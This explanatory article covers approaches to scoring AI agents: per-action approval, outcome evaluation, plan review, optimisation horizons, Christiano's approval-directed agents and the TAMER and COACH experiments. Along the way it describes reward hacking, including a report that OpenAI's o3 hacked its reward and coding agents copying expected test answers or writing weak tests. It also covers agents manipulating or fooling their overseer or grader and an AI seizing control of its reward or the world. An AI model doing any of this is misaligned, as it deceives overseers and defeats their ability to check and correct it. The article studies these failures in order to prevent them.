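# Approving single AI actions versus evaluating whole plans

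## What is judged, what the rater sees and how far training looks ahead

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The people who train or supervise an agent can score each action as the agent takes it, the results after it finishes, or its plan before it acts. The choice matters because training makes an agent do more of whatever scores well, including things that score well by mistake.

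The debate goes back at least to 2014, when the researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that would take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. An overseer is the person, group or other AI model whose judgement an agent learns from or has to obey. A rater is a human overseer whose scores or comparisons become training data.

### Rewards, returns and ratings

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat, which is the agent. The state is the situation in which the agent must choose, here the room's temperature, say 65°F. The action is turning the heater on or off. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The reward is the number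 the agent receives after each action, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out more or less random, and over many trials, training shifts it towards choices that earn more reward.

Now suppose the room is at 60°F. Switching the heater on earns nothing straight away, because a moment later the room is still cold. The payoff comes several steps on. Reinforcement learning therefore normally aims at the return, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines as the accumulated reward along a whole sequence of states and actions:

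return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They count in full when γ is 1, and only the first reward counts when γ is 0.

Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful email, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three processes. First, people give feedback on samples of the system's output, often by saying which of two they prefer. Next, a separate reward model learns to imitate those judgements. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

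The middle step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives two outputs scores of A and B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(B−A)). An output that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

With a reward model, raters don't have to judge every trial, but the agent learns from an imitation of their judgement, mistakes included. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which limits how much the agent can exploit those mistakes. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of a larger process. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, supplies the score.

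In ordinary chatbot training, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode. The single action is the whole course of action, so there is little difference between judging the action and judging the whole plan. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a single-step decision problem and contrasts it with agent training, where the objective is a discounted sum of rewards over many steps. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), successful attempts at office-type tasks typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool use, and the reward was either pass/fail or the share of the task completed. An overseer of such an agent could score each turn separately or give the whole attempt one score.

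### Actions, results and plans

Action approval is a score that an overseer gives a single action for how good it seems, not for its later results. Outcome evaluation is a score for a whole course of action, based on the results it produced or appeared to produce. The household robot used as the running example in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difference in scale. A person can comment on where the robot put a single object or on how it cleaned the entire room.

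Judging whole episodes gives the rater more context, but the training algorithm must then determine which of the many actions deserved the credit. Judgements on single steps are much easier to learn from, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they are often too tedious for people to supply.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for judging results, assuming that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. A rater who scores only the result of a Go game can leave the learning algorithm to work out which moves won it, while a rater who scores each move has to judge that personally. Scoring each action still requires less of people than giving demonstrations, since someone who cannot do a backflip could reward a robot's separate movements until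 it performs one. But the agent's performance then depends on how well the rater understands which movements help, and the rater also becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

The same paper contains a good reason not to rely on results alone. Feedback on results comes only after the AI has acted, and some mistakes are too harmful to learn from afterwards. For example, a personal assistant may send an email that it should never have written, or a cooking robot may use a poisonous ingredient.

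Plan evaluation, which scores a complete plan before the agent carries it out, is one way to catch such things early. Leike and colleagues suggest splitting an agent into a plan generator and a plan executor. The generator writes a plan that a person can read, as broad as a business plan or as detailed as a recipe. The user can review and approve it before the executor carries it out. The reviewer sees how the steps fit together, which a rater of single actions may not. But the reviewer has no results to go by, so they may approve a plan that reads well but fails.

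### Observation and horizon

Discussions of this choice often confuse it with two others, one of which is what the rater can observe. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging its movements from flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because both movements looked alike on screen. Scoring longer or shorter stretches of movement from the same angle probably would not have helped, though adding a second camera might have.

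Even raters with access to the facts can miss errors. In another study they cite, people who had unlimited time to check machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. The timing of the rating also matters. Raters give foresight feedback before they learn the consequences of an action and hindsight feedback after they learn them.

The other choice is the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps, starting with the action itself, whose rewards count when training adjusts that action. With a horizon of one step, known as myopic optimisation, only an action's own score reinforces it, while a full-episode horizon also credits it with the rewards from all later steps in the episode. Having a rater score each action does not determine the horizon, because the developer can still train the agent on the total.

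There are settings in between. A discount factor makes later rewards fade gradually. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a hard cut-off that counts rewards within a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. A reward beyond the cut-off can still affect how an action is trained, because it shapes how the agent learns to act later, and those later actions may fall within the first action's window.

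The length of any horizon also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. An agent that submits a twenty-page report all at once has taken one step, so myopic optimisation covers all twenty pages.

A one-step horizon doesn't have to produce a short-sighted agent. In non-myopic approval, the overseer can give an action a high score because it looks likely to be useful later. The foresight then comes from the overseer's judgment, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would get it from experience of which actions led to reward.

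### A research assistant with two sources

An invented example shows how much difference the horizon can make. An AI research assistant picks a source and then summarizes it, and a rater scores both steps. The assistant can choose either a reliable but slightly dull source or a sensational one.

| Source | Score for the choice | Score for the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
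| Sensational | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With the same ratings, one-step training favours the reliable source (0.8 against 0.5), while full-episode training favours the sensational one (1.5 against 1.3). If the developer discounts the second score by a factor γ, the preference switches at γ = 0.6, where both sources total 1.1.

Which assistant is better depends on whether the summary deserved its 1.0, which the table cannot show. If the sensational source had a real story that the reliable one missed, and the summary reported it accurately, then full-episode training led to better work than one-step training did. But suppose the summary was gripping and largely false, and its true reward, meaning its worth by the designer's own standard, was 0.2. The sensational route is then worth 0.7 in total, against 1.3 for the reliable one, and full-episode training has made the assistant worse. If the other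 three scores are right, the two routes are equally good when the summary's true reward is 0.8, so the rater can overrate it by up to 0.2 before the longer horizon makes the assistant worse.

Better ratings could fix either failure without changing the horizon. A rater who checked the claims in the finished work and gave the false summary 0.2 would lead full-episode training to favour the reliable source again. One-step training would favour the sensational source if the rater had the foresight to suspect from the start that it had found something real, and scored that choice at 0.9.

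Marking down the sensational source at the first step may not be enough to deter the assistant from choosing it. In the table, the assistant already loses 0.3 for that choice but gains 0.5 at the second step. Leike and colleagues note that larger rewards later can cancel out a penalty, so they suggest that blocking some actions outright can work better than discouraging them.

### Reward hacking

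If the 1.0 was undeserved, full-episode training produces an assistant that reward hacks, meaning it gets a high score through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as maximising a proxy, the score that stands in for the real goal, while degrading or bypassing the goal itself.

An early demonstration of reward hacking used Atari games, where the game's own score shows how well the agent is doing. Leike and colleagues report that researchers froze a reward model that had learned from human feedback and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's estimate of the agent's play kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls reward hacking a persistent failure mode. It cites a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward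 during testing.

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two forms. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. Examples include a chatbot that tells users what they already believe and a coding agent that looks up the expected test answers and writes them into its program. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy in which two or more steps are each necessary for the high return. For example, a coding agent might write weak tests and then write poor code that passes them.

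The research assistant's version also takes two steps. Picking the sensational source brings no benefit by itself, and the assistant could not have written the summary that scored 1.0 from the dull source. One-step training removes the reason to combine the two steps. But an assistant that already has the reliable source still learns to write whatever summary scores best, which will be an exaggerated one if raters like exaggeration.

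Multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch because there are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, as the weak tests do. The usual remedy, patching the reward, works only if somebody notices the bad behaviour. Training with a one-step horizon does not depend on anyone noticing. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that it is no guarantee, because a model may pursue reward hacks that this training never encouraged.

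Training an agent only on what overseers can see the point of beforehand also has a drawback. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained this way would probably never have played it. Ruling out such moves would clearly make a Go program worse, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the score is only somebody's rating, a move that baffles the experts and scores well may be brilliant, or it may have earned its score without being good, as the sensational source did.

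## Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano's December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* presented his proposal as an alternative to giving an AI goals. Most people writing about AI safety at the time assumed that advanced AI would pursue goals, and asked how to give it goals that people would find acceptable.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur can query a system that understands ordinary language. For each action, Arthur asks how good Hugh would call it, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

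Hugh may never hear about Arthur's decision, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would conclude after considering it at length. Approval-direction is therefore a way of making decisions, unlike myopic optimisation, which is a way of training an agent. Training an agent on one-step approval scores might or might not produce one that decides as Arthur does.

The drawback, as Move 37 illustrates, is that Arthur passes over a winning move if Hugh would still think it a blunder after hours of study. Christiano admits that the weaker of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the quality of the decisions, because Arthur takes only actions that look good to both.

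Such an assistant would save Hugh labour. He only takes part in imaginary ratings, so he can oversee any number of Arthurs without rating anything himself. The imaginary Hugh can also be a much better judge than the real one, with weeks to think, powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can judge smaller decisions too. Instead of rating chess moves, he could rate each choice about which line of play to examine next, and billions of sensible small choices might add up to a player far stronger than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or could itself oversee a more powerful successor.

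All but the first of these answers raise the part of the limit that comes from Hugh, but they also make him harder to predict. Someone could collect a thousand of Hugh's quick verdicts on chess moves, but Arthur would have to extrapolate to predict what Hugh would say after a month with a supercomputer, because nobody has a record of that.

### What Christiano hoped to gain

The first advantage is that nobody has to write down a goal in advance. To score outcomes, an overseer of a very powerful AI would in principle have to evaluate the whole future of the universe, which would take extraordinary wisdom. Scoring the next action takes much less. If something unforeseen happens, Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of in that situation, so Hugh doesn't have to decide beforehand how to handle it. An AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake by itself, whereas Arthur can change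 its own design, and even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change.

Developers could also improve the overseer and the agent together, starting with simple versions of both and using each generation to help build the next. Christiano expected this to work as long as the early overseers approve of moving to better ones and can recognise a real improvement. Recognising a real improvement is hard, and an overseer who mistakes a more persuasive successor for a wiser one will pass that mistake on to later generations.

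Christiano's third claim is that approval-direction fails mildly. If Hugh is apathetic and would only glance at each action, Arthur becomes a careless assistant, and Hugh soon notices. By contrast, an AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its user would otherwise correct it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up from about a year later, Christiano applies the same reasoning to an AI that could learn more about its user's wishes by taking the user's brain apart. The AI doesn't need a detailed model of the user to predict that they would object. Likewise, if the user would approve of the AI shutting down, it shuts down, even if it thinks it could be more useful switched on.

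Christiano later grouped the proposal with other act-based agents, which act on what the user wants done now rather than on a distant goal. Others in the group imitate what the user would tell them to do, or infer the user's short-term preferences. He argued that all of them tolerate error, since even a crude model of people predicts that people would rather not be killed. An agent with a nearly correct model would ask its user what to do, and the answers would improve the model.

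Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, doubted this. A machine might conclude from its observations that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and then do something terrible that maximises it. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being, so the question is how hard it would be for the machine to notice that. His reply is fair for familiar actions, about which there is plenty of evidence, but weaker for strange ones, and an agent that searches widely for the highest rating will consider many of those.

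### Driving across the bridge

Even a well-meaning and well-informed Hugh can mislead Arthur by using the rating scale badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. The table compares two ways of rating, with a detour as the alternative to crossing. The figures in its lower half are invented.

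| Rating rule | Action | Rating if the bridge would hold | Rating if it would collapse | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for any other | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings that reflect the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Under the first rule, Arthur drives across, because crossing is almost certainly the best action and the rule treats every mistake as equally bad, whether it wastes ten minutes or sends Arthur into the river. Under the second rule, Arthur takes the detour and would cross only if the chance of collapse were below 0.5 per cent.

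*Approval directed agents* describes two remedies. Hugh can give ratings that reflect how good or bad the possible results are, as in the lower half of the table. Hugh can also rate the action by what Arthur knew when it chose. Crossing then gets a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe, so if Arthur is only 99 per cent sure, it expects a bad rating even if the bridge holds. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

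The remedies have different weak points, which is a good reason to combine them. The first requires Hugh to get the proportions right. The figures in the table treat a collapse as 200 times as bad as a detour. If Hugh thinks it is ten thousand times as bad, the detour should score 0.9999, and few people can use a scale that finely. The second requires Hugh to know what Arthur believed. As a further precaution when the stakes are high, Christiano adds that Hugh should sometimes rate stopping to ask the real Hugh above acting, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when it only thinks it knows.

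### What Hugh has to know

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says that to rate an action well, an overseer needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". He imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer, Hugh, needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, but he doesn't need to find out where the diamond actually is.

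Suppose Arthur has seen a scan that makes box A 70 per cent likely. If Hugh has seen the scan too, he rates A higher and Arthur picks it. If Hugh hasn't seen it and the boxes look the same to him, he rates them equally, and Arthur has no reason to use what it learned. The weaker-ability limit thus applies to information as well as intelligence, so an expert overseer who is missing one crucial fact can do as badly as a novice.

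It also does no harm here if Hugh has peeked at the answer. Arthur then predicts that Hugh will probably favour A, which is the right choice given Arthur's evidence. A simple 1-or-0 rating works because a wrong pick is equally bad whichever box it is. In the bridge example, extra knowledge did harm only when combined with ratings that ignored the stakes.

If the overseer only has to match the AI's knowledge, developers could build one by letting people study a decision with AI assistants and training on their verdicts. The drawback is that a real process of reflection, which might last a week, has to replace the imaginary one. Christiano leaves open whether assistants can explain everything that an AI understands. In a later design, the agent usually just acts, but occasionally it describes its action to a person, who scores the action with help from other approval-directed agents that look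 for faults. Christiano expected explanation to be difficult. For example, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than having it explain why a particular rotor adjustment was the right response to a gust.

### Approval inside the agent

Arthur has to think to predict Hugh's ratings, and that thinking might itself be goal-directed. Arthur might run a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh. Christiano's solution is to apply the same rule to the internal steps, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. The rule cannot cover every step, since checking for approval itself requires moving data around inside a computer. At the lowest level, Arthur follows its program or a rule of thumb, as a goal-directed system also does.

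Internal approval could be important if Hugh sometimes overrates an action because he misunderstands it. An Arthur that only wants the highest rating may find that action and take it. If Arthur also needs approval for its thoughts, it has no reason to look for actions that Hugh overrates, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

*Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two ways to evaluate an agent's internal decisions. Developers could judge each one by whether it raises the rating of the final action, or give each one its own rating. Christiano prefers separate ratings where they are feasible. With a single final rating, Arthur's inner workings look much like those of an agent whose goal is approval. But separate ratings give Hugh more chances to make mistakes, and if the thoughts take place in a neural network that nobody can read, he has little basis for rating them. Christiano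 thought the most important question for further work was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without reintroducing goals in its internal decisions.

### Learning approval from examples

The version closest to modern machine learning, where Arthur has only examples of Hugh's ratings, is the hardest to define. At each step, Arthur predicts Hugh's rating of every possible action, takes the action with the highest predicted rating and records what it observes next. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including actions from long ago, and Arthur updates its predictions.

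Christiano compares this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise its future reward and would therefore gain by seizing control of the reward. Arthur only chooses the current action it predicts Hugh would score highest, so it has no reason to plan to raise its later scores. Arthur could still manipulate Hugh, because Hugh may enter his score after living with the results, and Arthur will predict a high score for an action that makes Hugh more inclined to praise it. Anyone else who can enter scores is also a danger. Arthur predicts what the record will eventually contain, so if it expects forged entries, they could affect its behaviour before anyone has entered them.

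Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the others and would not have used it where the stakes were high. In 2014 he also doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent by a blind search for systems that perform well, because data on approval are scarce, the search gives little control over how the agent works inside, and an agent that earned approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later came to think that ordinary neural-network training could probably produce one. Most of the later work uses such training, including the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which trains a model on approval without trying to make its thoughts approval-directed.

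### Does judging consequences bring the old incentives back?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 against training agents this way. His first objection was that it demands more of the overseer. When an agent sends an email, an overseer using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply before judging the email, while an overseer giving approval has to judge it immediately. To train a capable agent, Ngo argued, the overseer would have to foresee every method they wanted it to learn, and so might need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

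Ngo then argued that this sacrifice buys no inherent safety, since any set of approval scores has an equivalent in long-horizon rewards. Let M(s,a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define the reward as

R = M(s,a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 0.5 and an action with approval 0.9 that leads to a situation where the best action has approval 0.8. The reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. By the same formula, the rest of the episode is worth 0.8 if the agent acts well, so the return is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, exactly the original approval. A rival action with approval 0.6 likewise ends up with a return of 0.6. The agent trained on the return and the agent trained on approval therefore prefer the same action, and both may need to think far ahead to identify it.

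The algebra is correct, but it applies only to rewards derived from Hugh's approval. If Hugh would never approve of bribing an official, the converted rewards also discourage the bribe, whereas a reward for profit does not. Ngo's equivalence shows that a short horizon provides no protection by itself, and that any protection has to come from how the overseer decides the scores.

Ngo's deeper objection is that a competent overseer will score actions by their expected consequences, which may recreate the incentives of outcome evaluation. He imagined an agent writing a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and planning a book containing pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer tries to predict the rest of the book, absorbs the propaganda, and gives the paragraph a higher score. Ngo argued that if the overseer cannot predict the book in that much detail, they also cannot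 reward good plans that depend on such details. For example, an overseer of a rocket project would need to know months in advance why the agent was making a particular type of bolt.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Ngo that short-horizon training need not produce short-sighted thinking, but he argued that small errors in approval do much less damage than small errors in reward. One agent, trained on the score of a boat-racing game, drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action would not have approved of this. And if an agent rewarded for collecting berries tried to take over the world to get more, an overseer would see the attempt and disapprove. Ngo answered that an attentive overseer could also punish the attempt with a negative reward. Shah thought people were better at judging actions than at designing rewards.

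Ngo and Shah eventually traced their disagreement to whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they do so constantly, through habits and moral rules. Few people, for example, work out the long-term effects before rejecting killing one person to give his organs to five others. The rocket example is also less of a problem if the work proceeds in stages, because someone who has approved a design can check a bolt against the drawing without foreseeing the launch. Ngo's argument is strongest for the work people most want from a very capable AI, where there is no approved design to check against and the value of a step lies in consequences that only the agent can see.

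Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval that range from approving single actions to evaluating whole plans. In the most restrictive, an action gets credit only to the extent that it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, but doesn't watch what the agent does next. In the least restrictive, the overseer plays out the whole episode in the real environment and makes the same calculation as reinforcement learning, which brings back all its incentives. They also warn that an agent able to influence its overseer could take the first step of a reward hack and nudge the overseer into completing it.

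### Searching for the grader's mistakes

AI safety researcher Alex Turner sided with Christiano in the discussion of Ngo's argument. He pointed out that many separate judgements would have to fit together before approval led to a dangerous course of action. In 2022, however, he criticized approval-directed agents on different grounds.

Turner's criticism applied to any agent that aims for a high rating from a grader, whether the grader is a person, a program or an imaginary panel of experts. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. The second child gains by finding ways to fool her, and he will get better at this as he gets cleverer. Likewise, an AI that wants its plans to be rated highly as diamond-making plans doesn't care about diamonds. Turner thought it about 95 per cent likely that developers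 would fail to train a grader that could withstand an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90 per cent likely even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the agent.

The problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. Suppose that many actions are equally good, that Hugh's ratings of them contain random errors following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that Arthur predicts the ratings perfectly. The highest-rated action will be overrated by about 0.15 on average if there are 10 actions, 0.32 if there are 1,000, and 0.49 if there are a million. This happens even if Arthur intends no deception. Turner is concerned about an agent that deliberately looks for the errors.

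Turner accepted that approval-directed agents are less exposed to misleading options than agents that search over whole plans. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans but only ten possible next actions. That protection disappears when a single action can be a long piece of text. Even with a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 words, and Turner expected some three-paragraph actions to be seriously misleading. *Abstract approval-direction* had already conceded a similar risk, that an agent might optimise its actions so that merely looking at them distorts a person's judgement.

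Shah replied that giving an AI good values directly can go wrong in much the same way. A developer who accidentally rewards pictures of diamonds may end up with an AI that values the pictures themselves and pursues them just as hard. He also argued that a grader can be imperfect as long as the agent cannot find its remaining mistakes. Turner answered that slightly wrong values can still lead to good results, because an agent that cares about diamonds will try to avoid being fooled about them, whereas one that cares about the grader's verdict will try to fool the grader.

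Another reply is that a description which scrambles Hugh's judgement may have no effect when Arthur carries it out. This helps if Arthur only imagines Hugh reading the description, but less if a real Hugh reads it during training or if it persuades him to allow something harmful.

Turner's argument fits the Arthur of 2014 closely, at least without internal approval, because Arthur simply looks for the action with the highest rating. It applies less clearly to a model that developers train on approval scores. Turner excluded grades used as a training signal from his argument, since training on a score doesn't necessarily make an agent want the score. Developers can also limit the search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, mentions agents that take the first action above some threshold and agents that choose at random among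 the best few per cent. It acknowledges that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback, but argues that short-horizon training leaves much less room for gaming the specification.

### Approval without iterated amplification

Christiano's answer to the weaker-ability limit developed into iterated distillation and amplification. A person works with copies of the current AI to make better judgements than either could alone, developers train a new AI on the results, and the cycle repeats. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way human brains do, has never believed that these methods would scale to very powerful AI, but in 2026 he argued that approval-direction is worth keeping from them.

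Byrnes started from a comparison that Abram Demski, another researcher, made in 2018. An agent that wants its future self to register a high score has a reason to tamper with whatever computes the score. It usually has no such reason if it evaluates plans with its current scoring rule, because a plan to rewrite the rule usually scores badly under that rule. The same approach might work with a human overseer. An agent that wants Hugh's future approval could gain by brainwashing him, but an agent that asks what Hugh thinks of the plan now would find that he objects to being brainwashed.

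Byrnes treats human pride as evidence that a mind can work this way. Someone who admires an honest friend, and takes pride in being honest too, would love that friend's praise. But he normally wouldn't lie to get it, even if he were sure of succeeding, because he imagines the friend being appalled by the plan. So the motive can coexist with general intelligence, at least in people.

Byrnes did not claim to know how to build it into an AI, and two problems Demski had raised remain. The agent would evaluate far too many plans for a person to check, so it needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, and the stand-in may be wrong. The stand-in is also limited to Hugh's knowledge. If the agent is inventing a new technology and considers an idea in terms Hugh has never heard of, his imagined opinion of it is not useful. A commenter later pointed out that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is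 good, nothing in the design corrects it. A real overseer might notice the drift, but only by looking at what the agent does.

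## Agents trained by a person's signal after each action

Six years before Christiano's essay, two computer scientists built agents that took whichever action they predicted a person would rate most highly. Unlike Hugh's hypothetical ratings, these came from a person who watched the agent play a game and pressed one key for good and another for bad.

### TAMER

The method comes from *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008). The agent keeps a model that predicts the signal each action would bring. When a signal arrives, the agent moves the model's prediction part of the way towards it. For its next move, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It doesn't update the model when the person gives no signal, because the person may be distracted or satisfied.

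A TAMER agent doesn't add up future signals, because Knox and Stone assumed that raters already take an action's long-term effects into account. TAMER therefore combines non-myopic approval with a one-step horizon.

A signal after each action makes assigning credit much easier, and the main difficulty left is the rater's reaction time. One task in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the agent spreads each signal over the actions it took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

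Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The fastest comparable program that learned by itself needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The agents improved little after the third game, and most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth because they thought they had taught all they could. Other programs reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple learning method limited the agents, so the gap doesn't show how much the trainers knew about Tetris.

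In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts and performed about as well as it did after that. Both tasks suit a rater who judges each action immediately, because the screen shows everything that matters. Knox and Stone left open how to adapt the method to behaviour that the rater cannot see or whose results arrive late.

### What happens when training adds up the signals

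Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the agent to maximize the total of these signals. Suppose a rater teaching a robot to leave a maze gives it 0.2 for each step that looks reasonable and 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode. If the robot can walk in a circle and still get 0.2 per step, ten steps of circling bring 2, twice the reward for exiting. A larger exit reward only increases the number of steps needed to exceed it. If the exit is worth 100, 501 steps of circling are enough.

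Discounting helps if it is severe enough. Circling forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − γ), which exceeds the reward of 1 for leaving whenever γ is above 0.8. An agent with a one-step horizon that is next to the exit compares 0.2 with 1 and leaves. Further away, it will head for the exit as long as the rater scores steps toward the exit higher than steps around the circle.

Four years after the Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* showed that such loops are common because people tend to give more praise than criticism. Of 46 raters in earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive than negative signals in total, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

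The researchers trained new agents on models of 19 raters' signals from Mountain Car, using different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced agents that ran out of time without reaching the top of the hill, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents were succeeding by the standard they had learned from, since with every model an agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than one at γ = 0.

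Those raters had taught agents with a one-step horizon and might have signalled differently to an agent that planned ahead. A second experiment tested this by having 42 people train a robot in a small maze while it used one of five discount factors. People succeeded less often when the factor was higher. Some adapted by punishing more, and one remarked that the robot hardly responded to the reward key. Even so, the final signals from 35 of the 42 people included at least one loop that the robot could repeat for a net gain in reward. The results apply to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, where finishing means losing future praise.

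### What people's signals measure

A rater who praises one step along a circular path probably doesn't mean to reward the agent again for every lap. The praise may reflect how the step compares with what the agent usually does, or with what it could have done instead.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people scored the same step differently depending on what the learner had done before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones, scoring each step from −50 to 50. In its last walk, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants gave the first step of that walk an average of 9.8 when the dog had improved after walking straight through the green squares, −18.3 when it had taken the same roundabout route before, and −10.8 when it had got worse after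 taking the best route.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves in this way, the advantage. Let V(s) be the return the agent can expect from situation s if it carries on with its current policy. Let Q(s,a) be the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows that policy. The advantage is the difference:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose three actions have expected returns of 2, 5 and 8. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of +3. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, V is about 8 and the same middle action has an advantage of −3. MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar example to explain why good teachers first reward a half-right action and later punish it.

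The dog experiment doesn't fit this perfectly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet participants marked it down, and they were no harsher on the dog that had got worse. They seem to have compared the step partly with the dog's habits and partly with the best route.

A stricter version of the measure calculates Q and V for an agent that acts perfectly from then on. V(s) is then the highest Q(s,a) available, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. Since V(s) is the same for all actions in a situation, the action with the highest advantage also has the highest Q. Q already includes everything that follows, so an agent with the correct advantages can act perfectly by picking the action with the highest one at each step, without looking ahead. If advantages are measured against an imperfect current policy, picking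 the highest one improves the policy, but the rater may have to judge again before the agent finds the best action.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm for this second kind of feedback. COACH uses each signal directly to make an action more or less likely, whereas TAMER treats it as an estimate of a fixed quantity. They compared both algorithms with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's total future reward. A program supplied three kinds of feedback in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on hazards.

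| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only: +5 for the goal, −1 for a hazard | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, unless each signal also credited earlier actions |
| The same, plus 1 for each correct action | Failed by avoiding the goal | Learned well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage over current behaviour | Slow, with 14% of runs still poor after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

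The loop problem appears again in the middle row. Praise for correct steps helped the methods that treated each signal as a judgment of one action, but it caused the method that added up the signals to fail.

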